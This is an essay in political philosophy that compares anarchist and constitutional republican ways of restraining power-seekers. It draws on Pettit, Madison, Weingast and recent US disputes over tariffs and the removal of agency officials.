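# Restraining Power-Seekers With and Without a State: Anarchist and Constitutional Republican Checks Compared

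## Power, domination and the two kinds of check

Political philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about who restrains those strong enough to restrain everyone else. A body strong enough to protect people from a warlord, a violent neighbour or a predatory employer is also strong enough to prey on them. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls this the old question of "who will guard people in turn against their guardian". Constitutional republicans answer it by keeping a strong protector, the state, and dividing its power among offices that can block one another. Anarchists want no such protector and rely instead on rivalry among power-seekers, public scrutiny and institutions too scattered for anyone to seize. Both camps say they want a life in which nobody has a master, so both can be judged by the same measure.

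### What domination is

A slave may have a good-natured, lazy owner who never whips him, seldom gives him orders, and lets him spend most days as he likes, even though the law allows the owner to do whatever he pleases. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, held that people are free so far as nobody interferes with their choices, and on that view this slave has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that the view also has an odd implication, which is that a slave who gets better each year at reading his owner's moods, and so at staying on his good side, becomes freer each year.

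Republicans think an owner's standing power makes a slave unfree even when the owner does not interfere. Domination, in this sense, is exposure to another agent's power to interfere in your choices when that power is not suitably controlled, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Non-domination, the republican idea of freedom, is the condition in which nobody has such power over you. Berlin compared a free choice to a row of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will. Slavery is the plainest case of domination, but a wife is also dominated if her husband has legal powers that she lacks, and so is a worker whose employer can dismiss her on a whim, however decent the husband or employer may be.

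Critics since the eighteenth-century theologian William Paley have objected that non-domination is only security against interference. Republicans reply that a very kind master also offers this security but is still a master. Their remedy is to reduce his power, whereas the old books of advice to princes tried to make him a better ruler. A run of mild rulers therefore proves little about a constitution, or about a village without one, until someone works out what would have happened if one of them had turned cruel.

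Domination comes in degrees. On Pettit's formula, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger", so anything that makes interference riskier for him reduces the domination, even if it does not end it. Republicans disagree about what it takes for power to be suitably controlled. Some hold that effective rules known to everyone are enough, while others, including Pettit, hold that the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, whatever she says. Bob can then frustrate her, but he does not dominate her because he is following her instructions. The second view is the better guide to the position of women, servants or foreigners who live under settled rules and have no say in them, because the first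 might count a strictly applied caste rule as controlled power and the second could not.

Pettit proposes the eyeball test as a practical test of freedom. People are free if they can look one another in the eye without an imbalance in the power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether people have such reason, not on how they feel, so a timid citizen who trembles before an equal passes and a defiant slave who stares down his owner fails. It also allows some inequality. One citizen may own a yacht when another does not, provided the owner cannot push the other around. Local standards settle what counts as a good reason, so a society could judge its members freer than they are.

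Pettit's companion test for governments is the tough-luck test. Someone who loses out from a law should have grounds to attribute the loss to bad luck under a system that everyone controls equally, and no grounds to blame a hostile will among those in power.

### States, and societies without them

A state is a body that claims and exercises the exclusive right to enforce its rules over a population. This rough definition descends from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. In *A State-Tolerant Anarchism*, Jesse Spafford (2023) examines twelve definitions and finds none that would serve an anarchist who wants to abolish states simply because they are states. Such an anarchist needs a definition that covers the governments we ordinarily call states, and on which any state is unjust and abolishing it removes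 the injustice.

Each candidate definition of a state fails one condition or the other. If a state must actually prevent all unauthorised violence, then no states exist, because every country has gangs. If it need only claim special authority, then someone who announces his authority to his friends is a state, even though he has wronged nobody. If a state is any group that tries to stop all force it has not authorised, then an armed group that authorised exactly the acts anarchists approve of, and forbade the rest, would be a blameless state. Adding unjust conduct to the definition solves that problem, but makes "states are unjust" true by definition and therefore uninteresting.

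Spafford argues against the moral claim, and he allows that other definitions might be acceptable for other purposes. A definition with vague boundaries is adequate for comparing societies, as long as one remembers that exclusive enforcement is a matter of degree and that some armed movements are borderline cases.

A stateless order is a society with rules, and often with enforcement, but with no exclusive enforcer, meaning a body that punishes people for enforcing the rules without its permission. It may well have courts. A respected outsider can hear a quarrel and give judgment, and the winner's relatives can then collect the debt, or the neighbours can refuse to deal with the loser until he pays. The political theorists Ruth Kinna and Alex Prichard (2019), in *Anarchism and non-domination*, insist that anarchists have never used "anarchy" to mean lawlessness. Prichard (2018), in *Freedom*,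 finds that most anarchist groups, including the big anarcho-syndicalist unions, which hoped to replace employers and governments, treated common institutions as a condition of freedom. Not all anarchists renounce force. The Italian anarchist Errico Malatesta endorsed excluding people who persistently broke the rules, as *Domination, the State and Anarchism* notes.

### Republicans and anarchists

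Constitutional republicanism grew out of admiration for Rome, whose mixed constitution Polybius and Cicero praised because no person or body ruled alone. Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century, Montesquieu and the American founders carried the idea forward. James Harrington described the goal as an "empire of laws and not of men". On this view good law creates freedom, because without it the stronger party in any quarrel does as he likes. The law must therefore protect citizens from each other, and the constitution must protect them from lawmakers. The classical writers usually reserved this protection for propertied, native-born men. Their modern heirs, chiefly Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner, regard that restriction as a prejudice that can be removed from the theory.

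Anarchists disagree about property. Social anarchism rejects both the state and private ownership of the means of production, and favours federations of self-governing groups. Its best-known early thinkers were the Frenchman Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and the Russians Mikhail Bakunin and Peter Kropotkin. Market anarchism keeps private property and would have competing firms supply law and protection. The American economist Murray Rothbard was a leading advocate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) treats both as forms of anarchism, but they disagree about who dominates. Proudhon thought that a freed slave with no land or tools had only exchanged one master for another, since he must work on an owner's terms or starve. He wanted to replace absolute ownership with rights of use negotiated among groups. Market anarchists do not think an employer dominates a worker who can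 leave.

Anarchists do agree in opposing the state. "If there is a State, then necessarily there is domination and consequently slavery," Bakunin wrote. In Kinna and Prichard's reconstruction, the social anarchist case starts from the tie between government and property. Exclusive ownership needs an armed body to defend it, and that body needs taxes, which pay for more force. Kropotkin argued that elites wrote law codes to fix privileges they already had. Tolstoy added that the people who must obey laws are never the people who write them. On the anarchist view, elections cannot end this domination because the constitution has already settled the most important questions, those of ownership and force. Bakunin also concluded that workers who captured the state would become a new ruling class. Market anarchists object that a state imposes its services on people who never agreed to them and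 uses violence to keep competitors out.

More recently, *Domination, the State and Anarchism* has argued that a state must be able to exclude non-citizens to keep its monopoly on force, but that excluding them on the basis of something as arbitrary as birthplace is an unacceptable way to treat fellow agents. This objection is strong on behalf of outsiders but applies less to citizens, and the paper grants that some states dominate people less than others do. A version of the objection also applies to a commune that may expel members, unless it expels them only for what they have done.

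Pettit replies that the state does not dominate people just by existing. He argues that nobody set up or maintains the worldwide system of states, so no agent's will traps us in it. Domination enters only through the way a particular government makes and imposes its laws, and citizens can control that. Kinna and Prichard regard states as the cumulative result of political decisions, many of them made in the interest of the propertied. Both accounts treat the outcome as largely unintended, but they disagree about whether people could now undo it. Bruno Leipold, in openDemocracy's *Anarchists and republicans*, describes the core disagreement in much the same way, saying that republicans think a suitably built state can hold power without holding it arbitrarily, while anarchists think no state can. The two sides also dispute whether freedom requires a state, which is a harder question.

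### Four checks and what they depend on

The separation of powers gives the making, execution and judging of law to different bodies. Checks and balances, such as vetoes, impeachment and court rulings against statutes, let one holder of power block or remove another. James Madison's design for the United States is the standard example. The arrangement needs officials who do not all belong to one faction, because a legislature, president and judges with the same loyalties have little reason to obstruct each other. It also needs soldiers and police who will obey a ruling against their own commander. Even when these conditions are met, courts and agencies keep some discretion because no set of rules covers every case, and a legislature can rewrite the rules. Modern republicans therefore add ways for the public to contest decisions, through appeals, the press and protest. Pettit concedes that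 none of this works unless people are brave enough to assert their rights.

Competition restrains power-seekers differently, because a leader who needs followers, or a protection firm that needs customers, must treat them tolerably or lose them to a rival. Rivals also make aggression dangerous, which reduces domination on Pettit's own formula. The check depends on exit, the ability to leave one leader, group or provider for another, and on there being an alternative worth choosing. It fails if the rivals merge, collude, or let one grow stronger than the rest combined. Writers disagree about how easy exit would be. The market anarchist Michael Huemer expects competition between security firms to make switching far easier than emigrating. Spafford answers that firms might serve only certain districts, vet applicants and impose their own codes of conduct, which would make changing firms more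 like changing countries.

Public scrutiny ranges from criticism and ridicule to refusal to cooperate and, in extreme cases, expulsion or worse. For it to work, people have to see what an ambitious person is doing and care about his bad conduct. Each critic also has to expect others to join in, because anyone who speaks out alone only makes himself a target. These conditions are easier to meet where everyone knows everyone. But neighbours can use the same pressure to persecute someone who is merely eccentric. Pettit himself lists gossip and mockery among the forms of domination that law cannot usefully contain.

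Decentralised institutions have no central treasury, army or command for a would-be ruler to capture. A statement published by the Center for a Stateless Society, an anarchist think tank, describes power as "widely distributed, making it harder for tyrants to usurp". Groups that must act together can send mandated delegates, who carry their group's instructions and whom the group can remove at any time. The local groups need their own food, money and perhaps weapons, and members who keep turning up to meetings. They also need a way to coordinate quickly, especially in war, without that arrangement becoming a new centre of power. Decentralisation offers little protection against a petty tyrant inside one of the groups, whose victims may have nobody outside to appeal to.

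Republics also use these three checks. Parties compete for office, newspapers expose ministers, and federal systems divide authority among provinces. Anarchists bet that such checks can restrain power-seekers without a final enforcer behind them.

### Comparing actual cases

Whether the wager succeeds is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from societies as different as a band of a few dozen foragers and a federal republic. The first thing to establish about each society is its scale, since a method that depends on everybody knowing everybody may not work once strangers join. The next is who could have accumulated power, and from what source, such as cattle, weapons, followers, an office or a gift for speaking. If nobody in a society had the means to dominate the rest, its checks have not been tested.

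Poverty, difficult terrain or a powerful neighbour can keep leaders weak without any help from institutions, so the check that a society's admirers credit may not be what actually stopped its power-seekers. The violence involved in restraining them includes feuds and private killings, as well as executions and policing. A check may also leave some people unprotected. For example, a chief's rivals may have restrained him on behalf of free male householders, who still did as they liked with wives and slaves.

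The last consideration is how the order ended, if it has. Takeover by its own leading families is strong evidence against its internal checks. Conquest by a stronger neighbour is weaker evidence, but it still counts because the order's institutions failed to protect its people from domination.

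## The United States Constitution: dividing power inside a state

The American Constitution of 1787 is probably the best-documented attempt to restrain power-seekers from inside a state. About four million people lived under it in 1790 and some 340 million do now. Nearly all of them are strangers to one another, so its checks cannot depend on neighbours knowing each other's business. A central government with taxes, an army and courts was an obvious tool for anyone who wanted to dominate such a population, and the drafters expected ambitious people to try to use it.

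### From Montesquieu to Madison

The starting point was *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), in which the French nobleman Montesquieu wrote that "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it" and that even virtue needs limits. His remedy was to set one power to check another. He distinguished the power to make laws, the power to deal with foreign nations, and the power to enforce and interpret the laws at home. A body that both makes the laws and carries them out can write oppressive laws for its own use, and if the judge is also the lawmaker, no settled rule protects the accused.

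James Madison, who played a leading role in shaping the Constitution, wrote the *Federalist* essays with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify it. Opponents who admired Montesquieu objected that the draft mixed powers it should separate, since the president could veto bills and the Senate would try impeachments and approve appointments. In *Federalist* 47, Madison agreed that putting legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands would be the very definition of tyranny. But he read Montesquieu as objecting only when one body holds the *whole* of another's power. He thought a partial share was harmless, and went on to argue that it was necessary, because a branch with no share in the others' powers has no way to stop them from overstepping.

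In *Federalist* 48, Madison explained why written boundaries between the departments of government would fail unless the departments also shared some powers. Several states had drawn such boundaries since 1776, and he dismissed them as "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution ordered the departments to stay apart, yet Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that the legislature regularly decided matters belonging to the courts, and that 173 despots (the number of legislators) would surely be as oppressive as one. In Pennsylvania, an elected council reviewed the state's government in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had breached the constitution many times. Madison feared legislatures most because all his examples came from states with strong assemblies and weak governors. To apply his argument to presidents, a modern reader has to reverse the roles of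 the two branches.

Jefferson proposed calling a popular convention whenever the branches quarrelled. Madison rejected the idea in *Federalist* 49. He thought legislators would usually win because they had the most friends and relations among the voters, and that frequent appeals to the public would wear away respect for the government.

Madison (1788) argues in *Federalist 51* that the great safeguard against concentrated power is to give the people who run each department both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others. A president can veto a bill, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to pass it over him. Congress controls the money. The House of Representatives can impeach a president, which means charging him with misconduct, and the Senate can remove him. Federal judges serve for life, on salaries that Congress cannot cut. The motive is the officeholder's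 own ambition, since a senator who wants to be important needs the Senate to be important. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote, and he conceded that the need for such devices reflected poorly on human nature.

The arrangement suits the republican idea of freedom, because it aims to weaken every ruler, including the well-meaning ones.

Madison expected the legislature to predominate, so the Constitution splits it into two houses with different electors and terms. The Constitution also divides power between the federal government and the states. Madison called this combination a "double security" because each level of government would check the other while its own branches checked one another.

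*Federalist* 10 argues that a large republic protects minorities from majorities better than a small one. Montesquieu, who had treated the proper size of a republic as a question of corruption, was usually read as saying that a republic had to be small. Madison defines a faction as any group whose shared passion or interest runs against other people's rights or the common good. In a small republic, one faction easily becomes the majority. A large republic contains so many interests and sects that a majority with a common oppressive purpose is less likely to form. If one does form, its members will find it harder to recognize their own strength and act together.

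That last point is awkward for the design, because people who want to resist an abuse also have to learn their own strength and act together. Pettit calls a group that could do so a capable team. Its members are not yet acting together, but they would know that they all wish to act and know of a way to do it. Distance hampers such a team as much as it hampers an oppressive majority. Market anarchists object more basically that all the branches belong to one monopoly.

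### One abuse and the checks against it

In early 2025 President Donald Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and taxed imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows a president to "regulate" importation during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. According to the Supreme Court in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he raised one rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% less than a week after imposing it, and to 125% the next day. He claimed the power to set any rate on any product for as long as he liked. Importers' livelihoods therefore depended on one man's will, which is domination in the republican sense even for those whose rates he left alone.

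The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision ruled out such provisions. Ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The veto, which Madison gave the president for defence against Congress, therefore also protects power that Congress has lent him. In 2025 a few Republican senators joined the Democrats to pass several resolutions against the tariffs, but Republican leaders in the House changed its procedure so that no such resolution could come to a vote there that year.

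Control of appropriations gave Congress little leverage either. It could have barred customs officers from spending money to collect the tariffs, but a spending bill also needs the president's signature, and refusing to pass one shuts down agencies that voters depend on. Tariffs also bring in money, with monthly revenue from import taxes peaking at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025, according to *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026). Impeachment was not a realistic option while Republicans held both houses. Removal requires two-thirds of the Senate, which has never convicted a president.

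Courts did stop the tariffs. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the 1977 Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Madison's *Federalist* 48 on Congress's sole "access to the pockets of the people". Two Trump appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, voted against him, an independence that life tenure was meant to protect. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett reasoned that Congress would not hand over so large a power in vague words. The three liberal justices reached the same result from the ordinary meaning of the statute.

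The ruling came about a year after the first tariffs, and refunds have taken longer. The government owes $166 billion to more than 330,000 importers and had repaid over $115 billion by August, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *American importers are one step closer to receiving $166 billion*. Thousands of small firms and individuals were still waiting in November, some because they had filed the wrong paperwork or had no lawyers. The trial judge ordered refunds for everyone, but the administration argued that only importers who had sued should get them. If it wins, importers will have to be able to afford a lawsuit to recover an unlawful tax.

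Trump also turned to other statutes. He imposed a 10% global tariff under a 1974 law that limits such tariffs to 150 days, then began replacing it under another section of that law, which requires a finding that a country trades unfairly. Trade lawyers whom Wiseman consulted in July expected high tariffs to return. Shoppers may notice little difference, but the president's legal position is weaker. He can no longer claim unlimited power to impose tariffs, and courts can test whether he has met the deadlines and made the required findings.

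Voters acted last, some twenty-one months into the dispute over the tariffs. In November 2026, with the cost of living a leading complaint, Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats, and two races were still undecided. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) notes that this was the largest majority for either party since the elections of 1990. Democrats' total in the Senate will rise to 56 of the 100 seats. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) reported that more than 40 Republican districts changed hands, although several Republican-run states had redrawn their maps before the vote. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

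### Rivalry between parties

Madison expected members of Congress to defend Congress. In 2025, House leaders from the president's party instead protected the president at the expense of Congress's power to tax. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by the American law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, explains why. It argues that the framers designed a government without organised parties, and that parties overtook the design within about a decade. A politician's career, policies and friendships are now tied more closely to the party than to the House or Senate. When opposing parties control Congress and the presidency, the branches therefore fight much as Madison predicted, but because of party rivalry. When one party controls both, the branches keep all their legal powers, but their members lose most of their motive to resist each other.

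The argument challenged an orthodoxy that junior high school students can recite, according to The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. The evidence for it is partly historical, since parties had visibly tied presidents to their allies in Congress by the election of 1800. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran examined major postwar laws and found that Congress gives executive agencies less discretion, and imposes more procedures on them, when the other party holds the White House. Impeachment also fits the pattern. The House has impeached presidents four times, and their opponents controlled it each time.

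Party unity also varies over time, and a divided party restrains its own leaders. For much of the twentieth century the Democrats combined northern liberals with southern segregationists, so a Democratic president could not count on support from a Democratic Congress. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt tried to add friendly justices to the Supreme Court, and the Senate defeated the plan even though his party held about three-quarters of the seats. That coalition broke up after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. According to *Why the Center Does Not Hold* (Pildes, 2011), the parties were by then further apart than at any time since the late nineteenth century. The separation-of-parties thesis therefore describes the present better than it describes 1937.

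However, David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) counted high-profile congressional investigations between 1946 and 1990 and found them about as common under one-party control as under divided control. His data end before polarisation was at its sharpest, so both findings may be right for their own decades.

Another reply concerns the value of partisan resistance. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) grants that parties check one another but denies that this is Madison's mechanism, and calls legislators who defend Congress only against the other side's president "situational constitutionalists". Such a check stops working when a president has the most allies. Wald (2007), a retired chief judge of a federal appeals court, and a co-author blamed Congress for letting its procedures deteriorate until it could not unite against an overbearing executive even if it wanted to.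 If so, a change of majority will help less than Levinson and Pildes imply.

Stephen Gardbaum extends the thesis. According to his abstract, as Election Law Blog reproduces it, party rivalry drives the separation of powers under every form of government, and the method of voting shapes the parties. Proportional voting is therefore a possible remedy, though the American debate tends to neglect it. It usually produces several parties, so one party seldom controls everything and coalition partners can restrain each other from inside the government. Levinson and Pildes suggested borrowing from countries that give the opposition its own powers. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry that the majority does not want.

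### What holds a constitution up

Party loyalty explains why officials may lack the will to resist a president, but not why a president obeys when they do resist. American courts have no troops, and the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. No higher body can punish a branch that breaks the rules. If one could, it would be the real ruler and would itself need to be restrained.

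In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats restraining a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler first decides whether to respect the rights of two groups, A and B, abuse one group, or abuse both. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing the other's choice. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in, because the ruler needs the support of at least one of them to stay in power.

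The following numbers illustrate the game, and others with the same ordering would give the same result. If the ruler respects everybody, he gets 4 and each group gets 8. Abusing a group costs it 6 and gains him only 2, since confiscation and fear waste much of what they touch. Resisting costs a group 1. If both resist, the abuse fails and the ruler loses office and gets 0. Suppose that he abuses A alone:

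| Who resists | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A only | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| B only | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Both groups | 0 | 7 | 7 |

B does better by staying quiet whatever A does, since it gets 8 instead of 7. A can foresee that it would have to resist alone and end up with 1, so it submits and keeps 2. The ruler gets 6 instead of the 4 he would get by behaving. He can do this without deceiving anyone or defeating A in battle, as long as B has nothing at stake. Sharing some of the spoils with B makes its silence more certain.

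Abusing both groups at once is riskier for him. If neither resists, he gets 8 and each group gets 2. A group that resists alone drops to 1, but if each expects the other to resist, both do, and they get 7 each. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what each group expects of the other.

Repetition can give B a reason to help A. Suppose the two groups understand that whoever stands by loses the other's help for good, after which the ruler abuses both and neither resists. If B helps, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, assuming the next ruler is deterred. If it stands by, it gets 8 now and 2 in every later round. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight B puts on each round compared with the one before. Helping gives B 1 less today but 6 more in every later round, and those later gains are worth 6d/(1 − d) today. B helps if they are worth at least 1, which is true when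 d is at least 1/7. Even a very short-sighted B will therefore defend A, provided it believes it would be next.

That proviso is the weak point. If B is confident that the ruler will only ever target A, B's future looks the same either way, and it will never give up the 1. The abuse of a permanent minority can therefore be as stable as universal respect for rights. Weingast calls a constitution that lasts self-enforcing, meaning that officials have an interest in staying within its limits, but the model does not guarantee that those limits will protect everyone.

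A written constitution can establish in advance which acts A and B will both treat as an attack, though Madison was right that a text cannot stop a ruler on its own. Without one, B might dismiss an attack on A as ordinary politics. This works best with clear rules, such as a fixed election date, and badly with phrases that each side interprets differently. Parties make coordination harder because the ruling party's supporters are already in B's position and may sincerely believe that A deserved the attack.

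*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) later applied the same mechanism to law in general. It describes a legal order with no central enforcer, which survives because ordinary people withdraw cooperation from rule-breakers or damage their reputations. A republic therefore depends, at its highest level, on the kind of decentralised sanction that anarchists want to use at every level. The republican advantage, if there is one, is that the state's institutions give resisters something to coordinate around, such as a court ruling or an election date on which everyone can act at once.

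### Slavery and its aftermath

For its first three-quarters of a century, the Constitution coexisted with slavery, the most complete form of domination. In 1860, Southern masters held nearly four million people as slaves, about one in eight people in the country. Most of the Constitution's checks were working, and they protected the masters' power.

The drafters let southern states count three-fifths of their slaves toward their seats in the House, which gave slaveholders more representatives and more weight in choosing presidents. Federalism, half of Madison's double security, kept Congress from interfering with slavery in the states where it was legal. From 1836 to 1844 the House refused to consider petitions against slavery. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, the Supreme Court used its check on Congress to strike down a restriction on the spread of slavery in the western territories. A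 federal law of 1850 paid the commissioners who judged alleged runaways $10 for sending a person into slavery and $5 for letting that person go.

In the terms of Weingast's game, the enslaved were group A and most white northerners were group B, who had little fear of being next and many of whom profited from cheap cotton. The Constitution's checks did not free anyone, though a standard defence may be right that its drafters could not have formed a union on any other terms and that its principles later served the abolitionists. Slavery ended after a war in which at least 600,000 soldiers died, with a constitutional amendment in 1865 that the defeated states had to accept.

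Congress then used its powers on behalf of the freed people, and for a few years Black men voted and held office across the South. The law-review history *The Separation of Powers* describes what followed as a counter-revolution, in which the white South returned to power violently in the 1870s and Congress's civil rights legislation fell. Earlier Congresses had treated the separation of powers as open to change by statute, but the new generation of politicians, judges and historians held that the founders had settled it for good. Most Black southerners could not vote again until federal legislation in 1965, and women had no national right to vote until 1920. Elections restrain rulers only on behalf of people who can vote, and most adults could not vote for most of American history.

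### 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the Supreme Court returned to the dispute over who settles the separation of powers. Since 1935, a decision called *Humphrey's Executor* had let Congress protect the heads of certain agencies from dismissal without good cause. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a cause. On 29 June the Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. According to Sherman's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026), the same reasoning extends to bodies that oversee labour relations, product safety and the civil service, where Trump had also dismissed members.

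Roberts defended the ruling as a matter of democratic control. He wrote that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer for them "to the people" (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Republicans of Pettit's kind have reason to take this argument seriously, since an official whom voters cannot reach also holds uncontrolled power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Congress had written the protections against dismissal into statutes that presidents had signed.

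Both sides of the debate over the president's removal power can cite Madison. In the First Congress in 1789, he argued that the president must be able to remove the heads of executive departments. He also suggested that the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work resembled a judge's, should not serve purely at the president's pleasure. Whatever the history, a commissioner whom the president can fire for an unwelcome decision has good reason to defer to the president, and so does any business or union whose case she is deciding.

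The exception was the Federal Reserve, where Lisa Cook, a governor, kept her post by five votes to four while she contests Trump's attempt to dismiss her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court found that the administration had not let her argue her side (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). This protection is narrow and procedural, and it may not last beyond her case.

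Congress's control over spending also weakened. A 1974 law lets a president ask Congress to cancel spending it has already approved and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In August 2025 the administration asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid with less than 45 days left in the budget year, so that the money would expire whether or not Congress agreed. Aid groups sued and won a court order requiring the administration to spend it. The Supreme Court suspended the order in September, with three justices dissenting, because it thought at that early stage that the 1974 law probably barred such suits, though the law allows the head of Congress's audit office to sue. Congress could have pressed him to do so or passed legislation to get the money spent, but the president's party controlled both houses.

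Compliance with court orders has been mixed. The government stopped collecting the emergency tariffs and has repaid most of the money, even though courts have no troops to enforce their orders. It complied less readily with court orders about deportations. In March 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered officials to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan detainees, but the planes landed in El Salvador anyway. He found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, and appeals judges then interrupted the proceedings more than once. The government had also sent a Salvadoran man, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, to a prison there despite an earlier order forbidding it. In April the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate his release, and in June the government brought him back to face criminal charges. The importers were numerous and rich, and they had the support of twelve states. The deportees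 had lawyers and some public sympathy but no votes, and Weingast's model would roughly predict the weakest protection for such a group.

Scholars and lawyers disagree about how much the new majority can do. House Democrats announced a task force on corruption and began telling Trump's associates to preserve documents before taking office, as Levinson and Pildes would have predicted. *Democrats eye sweeping probes of Trump and his allies* (Stanton, 2026) describes the obstacles. A simple majority of the House can impeach, but conviction would need the votes of at least eleven Republican senators. The Supreme Court has given presidents broad immunity for official acts, and Trump can pardon his subordinates. Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime, but for the next two years only Trump's own Justice Department could prosecute it. Neama Rahmani, a former federal prosecutor, expects "political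 theater". Shanlon Wu, also a former federal prosecutor, thinks a full public record is worth having for its own sake. He adds that future prosecutors could use it and that a federal pardon does not cover state crimes.

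## Philip Pettit's society of good people: does freedom require a state?

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines a stateless society of good people and argues that even they would be freer with a state. Madison, who designed his checks for ambitious officials, wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." If Pettit is right, anarchism fails as a theory of freedom however well actual stateless societies have worked, because even the best one imaginable would leave some people at the mercy of others.

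### Two arguments for the state

Pettit also makes a separate, empirical argument for the state, based on people as they are. He claims that without a state, wealth and power gather in fewer and fewer hands, and that customs that develop on their own are very unlikely to stop this. The poor then lack the means to exercise their basic liberties, which are the choices (such as speaking, moving house or changing jobs) that everyone in a society can enjoy at the same time.

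The political theorist Daniel Guillery, in *Domination and Enforcement*, sets out the general form of such arguments. When resources are scarce, some people will restrict others' freedom if left to themselves. Only a body with exclusive power to enforce rules can feasibly protect everyone, and it can take away less freedom than it saves. These are empirical claims, so a well-documented stateless order that protected its members would count against the argument.

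No such evidence could affect the thought experiment. Everyone in Pettit's imagined society sincerely respects everyone else. The rich and strong do not interfere with the poor and weak, and they make sure nobody is left in need. Pettit objects that they behave well only as long as they accept the morality that requires it, so the weak still depend on their goodwill.

Suppose, for example, that one family in a valley owns the only bridge and gladly lets everybody cross. If the family stopped being kind, its neighbours would be stranded. If a state guaranteed a right of way and punished anyone who blocked it, the same people would still cross, and the state might never have to punish anybody. But the neighbours would no longer depend on the family's permission, and on Pettit's view that would make them freer. He concludes that a good state is "the source of a great and otherwise unavailable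 good", and that we should not feel ambivalent about it.

Pettit gives this argument little space, and his theory does not depend on it. The French republican Jean-Fabien Spitz goes further, holding that state coercion is tied to the concept of freedom, and some followers of Kant argue along similar lines.

Even taken at face value, the story of the bridge shows at most that somebody must be able to force the family to keep the bridge open, not that a state must do it. A council of neighbours or several armed households might do it without claiming an exclusive right to enforce the rules. Pettit could answer that these enforcers would hold uncontrolled power of their own, but so does a state unless someone controls it.

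### Three masters and one slave

Pettit answers that the people control the state. They vote, sue, protest and, as a last resort, rebel, and a government that knows this will back down. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) argues that this answer defeats Pettit's theory.

Pettit thinks that a powerful person's good character never makes the people under him free, because only an outside check can do that. He also thinks that the people, acting together, can check the state. Simpson starts from these two claims and argues that nothing outside the people checks the people. If they are strong enough together to bring down a government, they are strong enough to crush any one citizen. Each citizen therefore lives either under an unchecked state or among unchecked fellow citizens.

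Simpson uses a story about a slave with three masters to answer the natural objection that "the people" is not an agent, since it has no common mind and most of its members will never meet. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can. In one version, one master wants to hurt him and the other two, who are kind, refuse to help. The slave plainly depends on each of the kind masters, since either could change his mind and help to harm him.

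In the other version all three masters are kind. Two of them would have to stop being kind before the slave was harmed, but Simpson thinks the masters still dominate him. The slave still has reason to flatter them, and republicans usually treat the need to flatter as a mark of unfreedom. His only protection is how his masters happen to feel, which Pettit says is never enough.

Simpson illustrates this with a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. He is young, strong and armed with a knife, and he could fight off any single attacker. When an angry Brahmin looks for someone to join him in an assault, the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders. If every villager came to despise the caste system, the Dalit could draw water without worrying about danger. But only the villagers' convictions would have changed,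 and by Pettit's standard convictions do not make him free.

A republican might insist that only a single will can dominate. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who has written at length against the republican view, suggested a test of this kind without endorsing it. Under this test, a person dominates you if they would succeed in interfering with you if they wanted to, with everyone else's wishes held fixed. When all three masters are kind, none of them dominates the slave by this test.

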